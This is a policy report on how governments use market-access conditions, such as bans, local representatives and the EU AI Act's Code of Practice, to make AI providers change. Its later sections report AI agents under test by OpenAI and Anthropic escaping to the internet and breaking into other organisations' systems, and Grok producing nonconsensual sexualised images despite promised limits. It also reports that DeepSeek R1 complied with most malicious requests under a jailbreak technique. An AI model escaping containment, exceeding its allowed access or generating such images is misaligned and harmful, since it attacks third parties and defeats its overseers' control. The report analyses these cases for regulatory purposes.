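Russia has gone furthest in using companies' local staff as leverage. On 17 September 2021, the first day of a parliamentary election, Apple and Google removed a tactical-voting app made by allies of the jailed opposition leader Alexei Navalny after the authorities threatened to prosecute the companies' employees in Russia. Russia's "landing law" was not yet fully in force, so the companies had hired these employees for their own reasons. The law requires large foreign services to open an office in Russia, which ensures that the authorities will have local employees to threaten.

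Brazil, India and Russia all used the threat of jailing employees to put pressure on companies. They differed in what they ordered and in who could review the orders. Brazilian judges reviewed the suspension of X and published their reasons, although the same judge had issued the original orders and threatened arrest. In Russia, companies had no independent court to turn to.

A host country that wants safer products can avoid most of this danger by holding the company liable instead of the employee. Fines on turnover, frozen assets and a bar on new customers put pressure on the people who make the decisions. Jailing a local lawyer puts pressure on them only by frightening the lawyer's colleagues, and it may drive away the local staff who might have persuaded headquarters to take the law seriously.

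### OpenAI's representative in South Korea

OpenAI has appointed a local representative under South Korea's privacy law, but by early August 2026 it had not finished the equivalent step under the country's AI law. Since 2 October 2025, Article 31-2 of the Personal Information Protection Act has required a foreign business with a Korean subsidiary to use that subsidiary as its representative. A week before that date, the privacy commission urged 16 companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, to switch to their subsidiaries. The companies had until 2 April 2026 to do so. OpenAI updated its Korean privacy policy one day before the deadline, and Son reported for Digital Today that the commission had confirmed the appointment.

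Under the rule, a company with its own staff in Seoul can no longer avoid accountability by using an outside agent. The rule also requires little paperwork, since OpenAI only had to appoint a representative and state the appointment in its privacy policy. The commission checks compliance through its own investigations. Under the AI law, a company must also report its representative to the science ministry. A ministry official told Son that companies were still working out how much authority the representative should have, and that they worried more about the effects on their contracts and under international law than about the penalty.

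Anthropic has reported a representative under South Korea's AI law. It named its Korean subsidiary, but the individual it designated is a legal executive at headquarters. This compromise gives Korean officials a company within their jurisdiction and a person with some influence over decisions, without making a junior employee in Seoul answer for those decisions.

OpenAI's appointment gives Korean users with privacy complaints someone to contact. There is no sign that the appointment changed any of OpenAI's models, safeguards or tests.

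### Prompts, logs and model weights

For an AI service, the data is mostly prompts, the model's answers, and logs of who sent what. Storing it locally is feasible and needs no change to the model; OpenAI has let some business customers choose where it stores their data since 2025. As with iCloud, users' main concern is who can read the data. People tell chatbots about their illnesses, their marriages and their politics, so a government with easy access to the logs would learn a lot. This is an inference from Apple's case, because nobody has measured how localisation affects government access to chatbot conversations.

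A host country may go further and require the model itself to run there. The model would behave the same, since the provider would run the same weights. But if a local operator has to run it, as GCBD runs iCloud in mainland China, the safeguards outside the model become less certain, because the operator might weaken a filter or stop monitoring for misuse.

Running the model locally also means copying its weights to another site. Swire and Kennedy-Mayo found that physical security was the one control data localisation did not harm, but copying the weights gives the provider another building to guard. If each site had an independent 1 per cent chance of a theft each year, twenty sites would have about an 18 per cent chance of at least one. These numbers are invented, and no public data exists for estimating the real ones.

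In practice, some sites would be riskier than others. Large providers already run their models in many data centres, and one more with the same guards and equipment adds little risk. But a site in a country whose government wants the weights, and can dictate who works there and what hardware protects the keys, could add more risk than all the others together. The Thales episode suggests this is a realistic worry. The provider can encrypt the weights in storage, but the chips have to process them unencrypted. Hardware that shields the weights during use makes theft harder but not impossible. A provider could reasonably keep its most capable model out of such a country and offer a weaker one there.

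Splitting logs by jurisdiction would probably do the most harm to safety. Suppose a provider investigates anyone who makes ten suspicious requests in a day. An attacker who spreads 24 such requests evenly over accounts in the EU, India and the United States makes only eight in each place. With combined logs, the provider might notice that the accounts share a payment card or a device and count their requests together. If neither the EU nor India lets the logs leave, each local team sees only eight requests, too few to trigger an investigation. To understand an operation like the espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in 2025, a provider needs to see all of it.

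This too is an inference by analogy with ordinary cybersecurity. No published study compares how well an AI provider detects misuse with combined and separated logs. A provider might reduce the loss by running the same detection software in every country and sharing only warnings, but a useful warning has to identify the account or device, and European law generally treats that information as personal data.

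Hosts can avoid much of the problem by writing exceptions into the rule. Swire and Kennedy-Mayo suggest one that lets a company pass a security problem to experts abroad when local staff can't solve it. The EU similarly lets national incident response teams exchange personal data with their counterparts outside the EU if they follow data protection law. A host could let AI providers pool the records they need to detect misuse and still require everything else to stay in the country. The host would give up little, since its own citizens are among the people an undetected attacker might hurt.

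## Temporary bans on ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Grok

A regulator can also suspend an AI service until the provider makes changes. This is the most direct test of whether a country can use market access to get those changes, because the provider loses users until it responds to the regulator's demands. Regulators have suspended ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Grok in this way.

### ChatGPT in Italy

On 20 March 2023, a bug in ChatGPT showed some users the titles of other people's conversations. It may also have exposed subscribers' names, email addresses and the last four digits of their credit cards. OpenAI fixed the bug the same day and wrote to everyone the bug might have affected, including 440 people in Italy. It reported the breach to the data protection authority in Ireland, where it was setting up a subsidiary, but not to the one in Italy.

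The Italian authority, the Garante, learned of the bug from the press. On 30 March it ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy, and OpenAI took ChatGPT offline there. The Garante's objections went well beyond the bug. Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024) recounts its objections that OpenAI had not told people it was collecting their data, had no legal basis for training on it, and did not check ages although the service was meant for users over 13. The authority also objected that ChatGPT sometimes got facts about real people wrong.

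Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023) set nine conditions after a video meeting with OpenAI's managers. OpenAI had to meet seven of them by 30 April to get the ban lifted. The table combines two similar conditions about objecting to training.

| Demand | Whom it had to cover | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Explain how training uses personal data | Everyone whose data OpenAI had used | Published a privacy policy and help page on training |
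| Let people object to training on their data | At least people connecting from Italy | Offered Europeans an online form, and users an opt-out |
| Correct false information about people, or delete it | At least people connecting from Italy | Took requests by form or email while it researched corrections |
| Show a privacy notice before sign-up | Users in Italy | Added links to the home, login and sign-up pages |
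| Stop citing its contract with users as the legal basis for training | ChatGPT users | Cited its "legitimate interest" instead |
| Ask for users' ages and exclude minors | Users in Italy | Barred under-13s; admitted older minors who said a parent had agreed |
| Verify ages by 30 September | ChatGPT users | Hired an outside firm to check ages in Italy |
| Run an information campaign | The Italian public | Placed newspaper notices, which the authority found inadequate |

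OpenAI reported on 28 April that it had met the first seven conditions, and ChatGPT returned to Italy the same day, after about four weeks.

Several of the changes reached people outside Italy. ANSA's *More transparency, user rights from ChatGPT* (2023) quotes the authority as saying that OpenAI had given more information to Europeans and "in some cases, also non-European users". Cyprus Mail's *ChatGPT is available again to users in Italy, spokesperson says* (2023) reports that the new objection form was for users across the EU. This coverage roughly matched that of the GDPR, under which any other EU authority could have raised the same objections. In mid-April, the European authorities set up a joint task force on ChatGPT.

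OpenAI made one change worldwide on 25 April, when it let all users switch off their chat history, which also kept those conversations out of training. Mira Murati, then OpenAI's technology chief, said this came from months of work, not from the Italian ban. OpenAI had an obvious reason to say so, but other changes had also begun before the ban. OpenAI told the authority that it started documenting its legal basis for training on 11 January 2023 and added "legitimate interests" to its privacy policy on 14 March. The ban probably sped up work that OpenAI would have had to do anyway.

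The authority did not order OpenAI to retrain its models. OpenAI said that more than 99 per cent of its pre-training data came from public sources, such as the web archive Common Crawl. It said it could not exclude personal information in advance because the model needed it to learn how language works. If it could not correct a false statement about someone, OpenAI said, it would keep that person's information out of ChatGPT's answers. That may be a decent remedy for the person, but it does not change the underlying model.

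The age checks show how a provider can limit a costly safeguard to the country that requires it. A child can get past an age question by entering a false birth year, so the authority also demanded real verification. OpenAI hired Yoti, which could estimate a user's age from a selfie with an average error of 1.79 years, scan an identity document or check a credit card. Yoti gave OpenAI only the result. Garante Privacy notes that OpenAI adopted this system only for users in Italy. OpenAI began estimating ages much more widely in January 2026, after American families sued it over teenagers' deaths.

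The authority relied mainly on what OpenAI told it. It lifted the ban on the day OpenAI reported its changes, which left little time for testing, although it sent more questions in October. It also accepted an age gate that let in teenagers it had ordered OpenAI to exclude. It was much stricter about publicity. OpenAI had arranged an interview in La Repubblica and notices in two newspapers without first agreeing the content with the authority. The authority objected strongly, said later plans for television and radio fell below its expectations, and refused to let OpenAI use its logo.

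### What the ban cost programmers

Italy's ban on ChatGPT began so suddenly that economists could use it as a natural experiment. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024), in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, followed more than 36,000 users of GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They compared users in Italy with users in Austria, France and Spain over four working days before the ban began and four after.

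They found no significant effect on overall output. On an average day about 23 per cent of users did some productive work on the site, and the ban's estimated effect was a rise of 0.6 percentage points, well within the margin of error. The share of Italians who closed at least one reported problem in their code on a given day fell by 0.45 percentage points from an average of 1.4 per cent, but this result weakens once the researchers allow for the number of outcomes they tested.

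Less experienced users became more productive without ChatGPT. In the first two working days, they were about 10 per cent more likely to do something productive, and project owners accepted more of their proposed changes. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that these users had been losing time on code that they could not tell was faulty. ChatGPT may also have distracted them.

These results replace a much larger estimate. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) had reported that Italian developers' output fell by around 50 per cent in the first two business days after the ban. That version covered about 8,000 users, and the fall appeared only in software releases by people who listed an employer or other organisation. Total activity did not fall significantly. *Beyond Code* (2025) estimates an immediate 8.7 per cent drop in Italian developers'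 productivity, so even the direction of the effect is uncertain. A ban today would probably harm productivity more, because programmers now leave far more of their work to AI.

Many Italians looked for a way round the block. On the first working day after it began, Google searches about virtual private networks (VPNs) were 52 points higher, on a 100-point scale, than Kreitmeir and Raschky estimated they would have been without the ban. The average increase over the week was 21 points. Use of Tor bridges, which hide a connection and are hard for firewalls to detect, rose by about 9 per cent. The search figures do not measure VPN use, and neither measure shows who reached ChatGPT. Anyone who did was using the service that the authority had judged unsafe, without the changes it was demanding.

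### The €15 million fine

In November 2024 the Italian authority fined OpenAI €15 million for its conduct before the ban and for failing to run the agreed information campaign. It also ordered a new six-month campaign. OpenAI said the fine was nearly 20 times its Italian revenue in the period, which implies revenue of less than €1 million. Revenue that small can hardly explain why OpenAI responded to the 2023 ban so quickly. The company more likely feared that other European authorities would follow Italy.

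A Rome court suspended the fine in March 2025, on condition that OpenAI provide a guarantee for the full amount. The same court, the Tribunale di Roma (2026), annulled the whole decision on 18 March 2026 because the wrong authority had made it. Under the GDPR, a company with an office in one EU country deals mainly with that country's authority. Ireland's authority had recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary on 15 February 2024, three weeks after the Italian case formally began and nine months before the fine. The Italian authority argued that it could still punish breaches that had ended by then. The court held that the Italian authority should have handed the case to Ireland, as other national authorities had done.

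The court did not examine whether OpenAI had broken the law. ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026) expects Ireland to take up the allegations. According to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026), the Italian authority had not yet assessed whether to appeal. *Establish, Then Escape?*, a critique of the judgment, warns of an enforcement gap around a product's launch, because a company could release the product in Europe with no office there and open one before any authority finished investigating.

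Italy's power to impose emergency measures, which it used in 2023, is more legally secure than its power to fine. The court pointed out that any national authority may still take provisional measures when people's rights need urgent protection, even against a company whose lead regulator is Irish. The GDPR limits such measures to three months, which is longer than Italy's ban on ChatGPT lasted.

### DeepSeek in Italy and South Korea

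In January 2025, DeepSeek's free chatbot became one of the most downloaded apps in the world and raised the same privacy problem in two countries. Italy's data protection authority asked what data DeepSeek collected and where it stored them. The two companies behind the app replied that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. On 30 January the authority ordered them to stop processing Italian users' data, and Garante Privacy (2026) lists this order first in its review of 2025. DeepSeek had no EU office, so Italy did not have to defer to another authority.

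The DeepSeek app had already disappeared from Italian app stores and, unlike ChatGPT, it did not negotiate a return in the next few months. DeepSeek did respond to another Italian regulator, though. The country's competition authority later closed a separate case after the company promised clearer warnings that its chatbot can make things up.

In South Korea, DeepSeek cooperated. It appointed a local agent on 10 February and admitted that it had not paid enough attention to Korean law. On 15 February it suspended new downloads at the privacy commission's recommendation. Existing users could keep using the app, and the website stayed open, so the suspension limited DeepSeek's growth much as India's central bank had limited Mastercard's growth.

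The commission then investigated how the service worked and found that DeepSeek had sent users' data, without their consent, to companies in China and the United States. The data included the text of users' prompts, which went to Volcano Engine, a cloud company affiliated with TikTok's owner, ByteDance. DeepSeek said it had used Volcano Engine to improve security and the user experience, and it stopped sending the prompts on 10 April. It also let users keep their prompts out of training, added an age check and published a privacy policy in Korean. The commission told DeepSeek to destroy the prompts it had already transferred. Downloads resumed on 28 April, after about ten weeks.

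Stopping the transfer of prompts was a substantive change. The commission could not have demanded it without investigating, because users could not see where their prompts went. It is unclear whether DeepSeek also stopped the transfers for people in other countries, or who confirmed that the old prompts had been deleted.

Throughout both suspensions, anyone in Italy or South Korea could download the weights of DeepSeek's R1 model and run them on their own computers. This kept their data out of China but left the model's weak safeguards in place, as it does for American firms that run the weights themselves. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation later tested a version of R1 that DeepSeek released a month after its app returned to South Korean app stores. When testers used a common technique for getting round safeguards, the model complied with 94 per cent of overtly malicious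 requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models tested. Neither privacy authority had asked DeepSeek to fix this weakness.

### Grok in Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines

Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, is built into X. Around the end of 2025, users began asking it to undress people in photographs, and it posted the images publicly. Many showed women who had not consented, and some showed children. On 9 January 2026, X limited Grok's image tools on its platform to paying subscribers, which made misuse easier to trace but did not prevent it.

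Indonesia blocked Grok the next day, and its communications minister called such images a serious violation of human rights and dignity. Malaysia followed on 11 January, after its communications regulator had sent two notices to X and xAI. The regulator said the companies' replies relied mainly on users reporting abuse after it happened, and it wanted safeguards that stopped the images from being made.

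On 14 January X announced that the Grok account on its platform would stop editing photographs of real people to put them in revealing clothing, such as bikinis, for all users worldwide. X also said it would stop users from generating images of real people in such clothing, but only in countries where those images are illegal. The Philippines still blocked Grok about a day later.

All three countries restored access within about three weeks. The Philippines did so after about a week, when officials said the developer had agreed to remove image-manipulation features of particular concern for child safety. Malaysia lifted its block on 23 January, saying X had put the required measures in place and that authorities would keep monitoring them. Indonesia followed on 1 February, after X sent a letter listing the steps it had taken. Its ministry said it would test the measures and could block Grok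 again.

The worldwide limit is the best evidence in these cases that protection spread beyond the countries that demanded it. But the three Southeast Asian blocks were only part of the pressure on X, and probably would not have led it to go so far on their own. Britain's online safety regulator had opened a formal investigation on 12 January, and California's attorney general announced one on 14 January.

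The limits also worked badly at first. Nine Reuters reporters uploaded photographs of themselves and colleagues and asked Grok to alter them, often stating that the person pictured had not consented. In mid-January, just after the announcement, Grok produced sexualised images for 45 of 55 requests. In late January, after Malaysia had restored access, it did so for 29 of 43. Rival chatbots from OpenAI, Google and Meta refused the same kinds of request. The tests show that Grok often did not behave as publicly promised, but the reporters were in the United States and Britain, so the results do not measure how well the local limits worked in Southeast Asia.

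### What suspension can buy

Suspensions led providers to comply when the regulator asked for a specific change that didn't require retraining the model. OpenAI added forms and age checks, DeepSeek stopped a flow of data, and X restricted an image tool. More was at stake when DeepSeek refused in Italy, because answering the authority would have meant accepting that European law applied to it.

Market size seems to have mattered less than the model of provider choice earlier in this report would predict. OpenAI earned little in Italy, and DeepSeek's app was free in South Korea. Most of what they stood to lose was in other countries that might have copied the bans. A small host country can exploit that risk if larger countries share its complaint.

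Regulators could have required more from providers before restoring access. South Korea's commission found the most important problem with DeepSeek by examining its data flows before downloads resumed. Italy accepted OpenAI's account within a day, and Indonesia let Grok back on the basis of a letter, with testing to follow. Regulators lose much of their leverage once a service is running again, so it makes sense to test first, at least when the test is as easy as uploading a photograph.

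A short suspension can be a good tool for addressing privacy problems and illegal images, even if the fix applies only in the country that ordered the suspension. Some of these fixes also reached people elsewhere.

These cases are much weaker evidence about whether a ban could make providers address the risk of cyberattacks or loss of control. None of the regulators asked for a test of dangerous capabilities, better protection of model weights or a change to internal testing, so the cases don't show whether a provider would agree to any of these. Providers might be just as worried about losing a market, but complying would be far more expensive. While in place, a block would also do little to stop attackers abroad or prevent accidents inside the developer's own systems.

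Checking the result would also be harder. Reuters needed only some photographs and ordinary accounts to find that Grok's limits were failing. A regulator would need specialist testers to check whether a model had stopped helping with cyberattacks, and access inside the company to check whether the model's weights were secure.

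## What EU supervision of general-purpose models has changed

The EU has gone furthest in giving a regulator both access inside AI companies and experts to test their models. Its AI Act is the largest trial so far of whether conditions on market access can reduce severe risks. Article 55 briefly sets out the duties of companies with the most capable models, and a separate Code of Practice for general-purpose models gives the detail.

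### The Code of Practice

Independent experts wrote the Code in consultation with companies and other interested groups. It came out on 10 July 2025, about three weeks before the Act's duties for general-purpose models began to apply. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes the Code's three chapters. Any provider of a general-purpose model can use the transparency chapter, which contains a form for documenting a model, and the copyright chapter, which offers practical ways to meet the Act's copyright duties. The safety and security chapter concerns only the few companies whose models pose systemic risk.

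Signing the Code is voluntary, but the duties behind it apply whether or not a company signs. A company that signs can show that it complies with the Act by following the Code, and the European Commission has promised to focus its enforcement on whether signatories do so. A company that doesn't sign has to prove compliance in some other way. *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that signatories could also expect less scrutiny and smaller fines. But *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) states that following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

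Under the safety chapter, a company first writes a framework for assessing and reducing systemic risks. The framework must define tiers of dangerous capability, describe the safeguards each tier would require, and estimate when one of the company's models will pass the highest tier reached so far. The company must finalize the framework at least two weeks before a launch and give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of finalizing it. It then reviews the framework at least once a year, and the review covers any occasions when the company failed to follow its own rules. A serious incident or near miss can trigger an earlier review.

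Signatories must next assess the model's risks, both by examining a fixed list and by looking for others themselves. The list covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. For each risk, they write scenarios, test the model with state-of-the-art methods, and estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be. Some of the testing has to be open-ended, in case the model does something nobody thought to look for. The estimate can be a probability or a word such as "moderate". Signatories run a full assessment before launch and lighter tests at set points during the model's life.

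The company then decides whether the risks are acceptable, leaving a safety margin for mistakes such as a test that missed some of the model's capabilities. If the risks are not acceptable, it must add safeguards and repeat the assessment before continuing. This is the most demanding commitment in the Code because it covers developing and using a model as well as selling it. But the company sets its own standard for acceptable risk and only has to describe and justify it.

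Safeguards must hold up against people who try to get round them. The Code suggests cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse some requests, filtering what users send and receive, or limiting access to vetted customers. The company chooses which of these to use, and so largely decides whether people outside Europe benefit too. For security, the company names the attackers it intends to withstand, including its own staff, and protects the model until it deletes or publishes the weights. A model weaker than one anybody can already download is exempt from the security requirements, which is sensible because a thief would gain little from it.

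Before launching a model, the company sends the AI Office a report with the test results, its reasons for going ahead and its plans for the next six months. The report must include at least five randomly chosen samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test, and the AI Office can ask for more. If a company reports that its model failed a hacking test, the samples may show that the model was close to succeeding or that the test was badly set up.

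After launch, the company must give independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market and to the version with the fewest safeguards. It may not retaliate against evaluators who follow its published rules, and it can normally delay their findings by at most 30 business days. It does not have to provide this access if the model counts as similarly safe to, or safer than, one it has already assessed.

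Signatories also commit to reporting serious incidents, and a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. They have to keep records before anything goes wrong, because the evidence may be lost by the time someone notices an incident.

### Who has signed

As of September 2026, the European Commission listed 21 companies as signatories to the whole Code, down from 28 names in April. Eight companies, none of them a leading developer, were no longer on the list, and one had been added.

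| Position | Companies | How they show compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Signed all three chapters | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and 14 others | By following the Code |
| Signed the safety and security chapter only | xAI | By following the Code on safety, and by other means on transparency and copyright |
| Not signed | Meta, Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek | By other means |

Meta's refusal to sign the Code is the most prominent. The company objected that the Code would hold back innovation and said Europe was on "the wrong path on AI", according to Newswav's *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code*. Google also had doubts about the effect on innovation, but signed. Refusing left Meta with less legal certainty, but it didn't remove any of Meta's legal duties or amount to leaving the European market.

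xAI did something odder. Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025) reported its decision to sign the longest list of obligations and leave out the two chapters that concern every provider. Five months later, Grok was undressing people in photographs on request. Such images are not on the Code's fixed list of risks, so the episode doesn't prove that xAI broke its promise. It does suggest that a signature says little about how carefully a company will treat harms outside that list.

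The encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* names Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek as major Chinese companies that have not signed the code. They have the same legal duties as any other provider for models they place on the EU market. Enforcing those duties will be harder, judging by DeepSeek's reply to the Italian privacy authority that European law didn't apply to the company.

### New practice and old practice with a new label

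Most of the leading signatories had safety frameworks before the Code existed. Anthropic and OpenAI published their first versions in 2023, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. At an international summit in Seoul that month, more companies promised to write one. A November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) counted at least twelve companies that had published or announced a framework, more than half of them in 2025. The Seoul promise had a deadline of February 2025, which explains many of that year's frameworks. The Code may also have contributed, but because companies could read drafts before it was final, nobody can cleanly separate the two influences.

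The contents also overlap heavily. In August 2025, METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, published a framework template that took most of its content from the Code's safety chapter and the rest from elements common to companies' existing policies (METR, 2025). A company could probably have turned its old policy into something close to the new format with a few weeks of drafting and no additional testing.

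In September 2025, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to the dangers that its framework tracks, two months after the Code put it on the fixed list. The timing is consistent with the Code having prompted the change, but the company had been researching manipulation for some time, and adding a risk to a framework doesn't reduce it. Other changes came too early to be attributed to the Code. Anthropic began protecting its model weights under a stricter security standard in May 2025, as part of its own policy.

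The frameworks were still weak once the duties applied. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve of them on 65 weighted criteria, using methods from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores were low, and the commitments were so vague that a reader could hardly predict what a company would do or tell afterwards whether it had done it. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that low scores may be natural in such a young field. Their study is a snapshot from December 2025, when the AI Office had no enforcement powers yet, so it can't show whether the frameworks were improving.

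A legal duty has the most to add on security, because customers cannot see how well a company guards its servers. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* cites a study which found that, under earlier voluntary commitments, companies had done best at marking AI-generated content, which customers can see, and worst at securing model weights.

The clearest change is that a signatory now has to give a regulator its unredacted framework and, for each new model that poses systemic risk, a report with raw samples from the model's tests. Companies used to decide how much to publish and in what form.

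### The first requests for information

Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that, for the first year, the AI Office could talk to companies but not compel them. The limits of this were plain by the spring of 2026. According to IAPP, Anthropic declined an invitation to discuss the cyber risks of its Mythos model with members of the European Parliament and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice.

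The AI Office's powers began on 2 August 2026. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates the first formal requests to 24 August. Mätzler is a lawyer who represents providers of general-purpose models and saw the process from their side. *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026) dates them to 1 September, which is too late, because Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported on 26 August that the Commission had used its powers that week.

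Euractiv, which interviewed the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, reports that more than 30 companies had to explain how they comply with copyright rules, while safety questions went to an unstated number of developers of the most advanced models. Mills's account is less exact, and says that more than 30 companies received questions about safety, security and copyright.

Those safety questions covered how companies stop people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, how they handle outsiders' safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model's use after release. These are all practices inside the company, so a filter applied only in Europe would not address them.

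The Commission sent the copyright questions to developers that had not published the required summary of their training data or had not answered informal queries. A year after the duty began, the AI Office was still trying to obtain basic paperwork. The fragmentation thesis assumes that companies will at least complete the formalities, but many needed a formal letter even for that.

The letters were titled "Simple request for information". If a company ignores one, the Commission can send a second, and ignoring that risks a fine. The AI Office has also opened channels for complaints, whistleblowers and firms that build on other companies' models, and appointed a lead scientific adviser to support its testing.

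### The inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic

In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI and Anthropic were testing reached the internet and broke into other organisations' systems. Foo reports in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* that the Commission was in talks with both companies by 31 July.

The Commission did not use its formal powers immediately. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) cites an Agence Europe report that the August requests went mainly to companies not yet in informal dialogue with the AI Office. By mid-September the Commission had not said whether OpenAI or Anthropic had received one, but its tone had sharpened. On 11 September a spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, said it was "high time" for providers to get their advanced models under control and added that the Commission could restrict or even recall them.

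Inside IT's *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026) reports that by 12 October Virkkunen had named OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies as recipients of binding requests. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that both American companies had handed over documents voluntarily and that the AI Office had found these insufficient. This is a small example of what legal power adds, since the regulator could demand more than the companies had chosen to disclose.

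A second round of questions followed in November, which Uuk (2026) summarises in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. The Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the two companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices in response. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are getting harder to monitor. In October, the Act's Scientific Panel, a group of independent experts that advises the Commission, had warned Virkkunen that many incidents may go unreported, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026).

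Formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic may open in December 2026 or January 2027, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Commission says it has "only sent requests for information" and is assessing the replies. As of 6 December, it had not announced any fines, model restrictions or compulsory evaluations under the Act. ENISA is testing Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, but the companies gave it access voluntarily.

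Four months is a short time for a regulator, and providers could still be penalised despite the slow pace. In October the Commission published draft rules for related cases involving AI products that are made by the developer of the underlying model or form part of very large platforms. Rijo (2026), in *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*, reports that the Commission would have five years to impose a fine, and that each of six investigative steps would restart that period, up to a limit of ten years.

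### Models that never leave the company

The inquiries raise the legal question of whether providers' duties, which depend on their placing a model on the EU market, cover models used only internally. The answer could decide how much the EU can do about loss of control. The agents escaped during testing, and Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, notes that in OpenAI's own account of the Hugging Face break-in, the model with the broadest confirmed role was a research model intended only for internal use.

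Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, thinks the AI Act does not apply when an agent breaks out of a test. The Act exempts research, testing and development, and Scannell told Euronews that it "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity". In his view, lawmakers never imagined such an escape, and it would be "a bit of a stretch" to treat one as putting a product into service. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but that phrase refers to planned trials outside the laboratory and fits an accident badly.

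The Commission reads the law more broadly. An official told Euronews that the Commission will not police the testing phase, but that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and then affects the EU market. The incident affected some of Hugging Face's EU customers. People familiar with the planned investigations also told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

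Andrš argues that companies can't assume a model is out of scope just because it stays in-house. The Commission's guidance is consistent with this view, since it counts some internal use as placing a model on the market. An unreleased model that writes the code for a product sold in Europe might count as placed on the market, because the provider needs it to serve customers.

Scannell has the stronger case about pure testing, based on the wording of the exemption. The virus theory also has a practical weakness, because under it the law applies only after damage has happened, and only if some of that damage is in Europe. If an agent escaped and attacked a hospital in Ohio with no European customers, the AI Office would have no claim under this theory, although the failure of containment would be just as serious.

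The AI Office can avoid much of the dispute by relying on the Code, which OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed. Both companies sell models in the EU that pose systemic risk. The Code requires each signatory to have a framework that takes account of the models it is developing or using, as well as those it sells. A signatory must also review its framework when an incident with one model suggests that the risks of another are no longer acceptable. The AI Office can therefore ask what an escaped research model implies for the models already on sale, without first proving that the research model was ever on the market. But a voluntary code can't widen the scope of the law. If a company rejected the question, the Commission would have to fall back on Article 55, and the Court of Justice might have to decide what that article covers.

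Whether conditions apply before a model is sold matters more as companies use their own models to do AI research. Andrš points out that systems that build their successors would often be deployed internally. A condition that applies only once a model is sold could miss the period when people are most likely to lose control of it.

### What the AI Office knows and what it can check

The EU's rules have produced a lot of information. OpenAI notified the EU of the Hugging Face break-in under the Act, and in September the Commission confirmed that the company had filed a report on another incident. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, doubts that the law required that report. If so, legal uncertainty led OpenAI to report more than it had to, which is better than reporting too little. However, Regnier would not say when the report had arrived, and OpenAI's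 leaders reportedly knew of the incident weeks before the company publicly confirmed it. A late report is much less useful to whoever the next agent might attack.

It is unclear whether supervision has made any model safer. Nobody has published a comparison of how easily people could misuse a signatory's models before and after the Code, and nobody can count the accidents that the Code may have prevented. The AI Office has not announced that a company delayed a launch or tightened its security because of the Act. The two companies whose agents escaped had both signed the safety chapter about a year earlier, which reflects badly on the Code. However, these incidents aren't a fair test of enforcement, because the break-ins at Hugging Face and at the three organisations that Anthropic's model attacked came to light before the AI Office's powers began.

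Civil society groups see a deeper weakness in that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain make this argument in an open letter to EU leaders, joined by two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell. They want the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about computing power and test results, and to be ready to escalate from evaluations to fines and removal from the market.

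The criticism is largely right. A provider calculates its own training compute, which determines whether the strictest duties apply. It also chooses its own threshold for acceptable risk, runs most of the tests and writes the report. When a promise is as vague as Stelling and colleagues found, a company can keep it without doing much. The random samples and outside evaluators are meant to correct for this, but the company also sets the criteria for choosing the evaluators who test its model after launch.

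The Commission has the legal power to examine models itself, with access as deep as an employee's. To use that power, it needs staff who can spot a badly designed test or a gap in a sandbox, and AI companies compete for the same people. The AI Office has been expanding, according to Fortune (2026). ENISA's work on two leading models is a start, but it covers cybersecurity and not other risks, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon.

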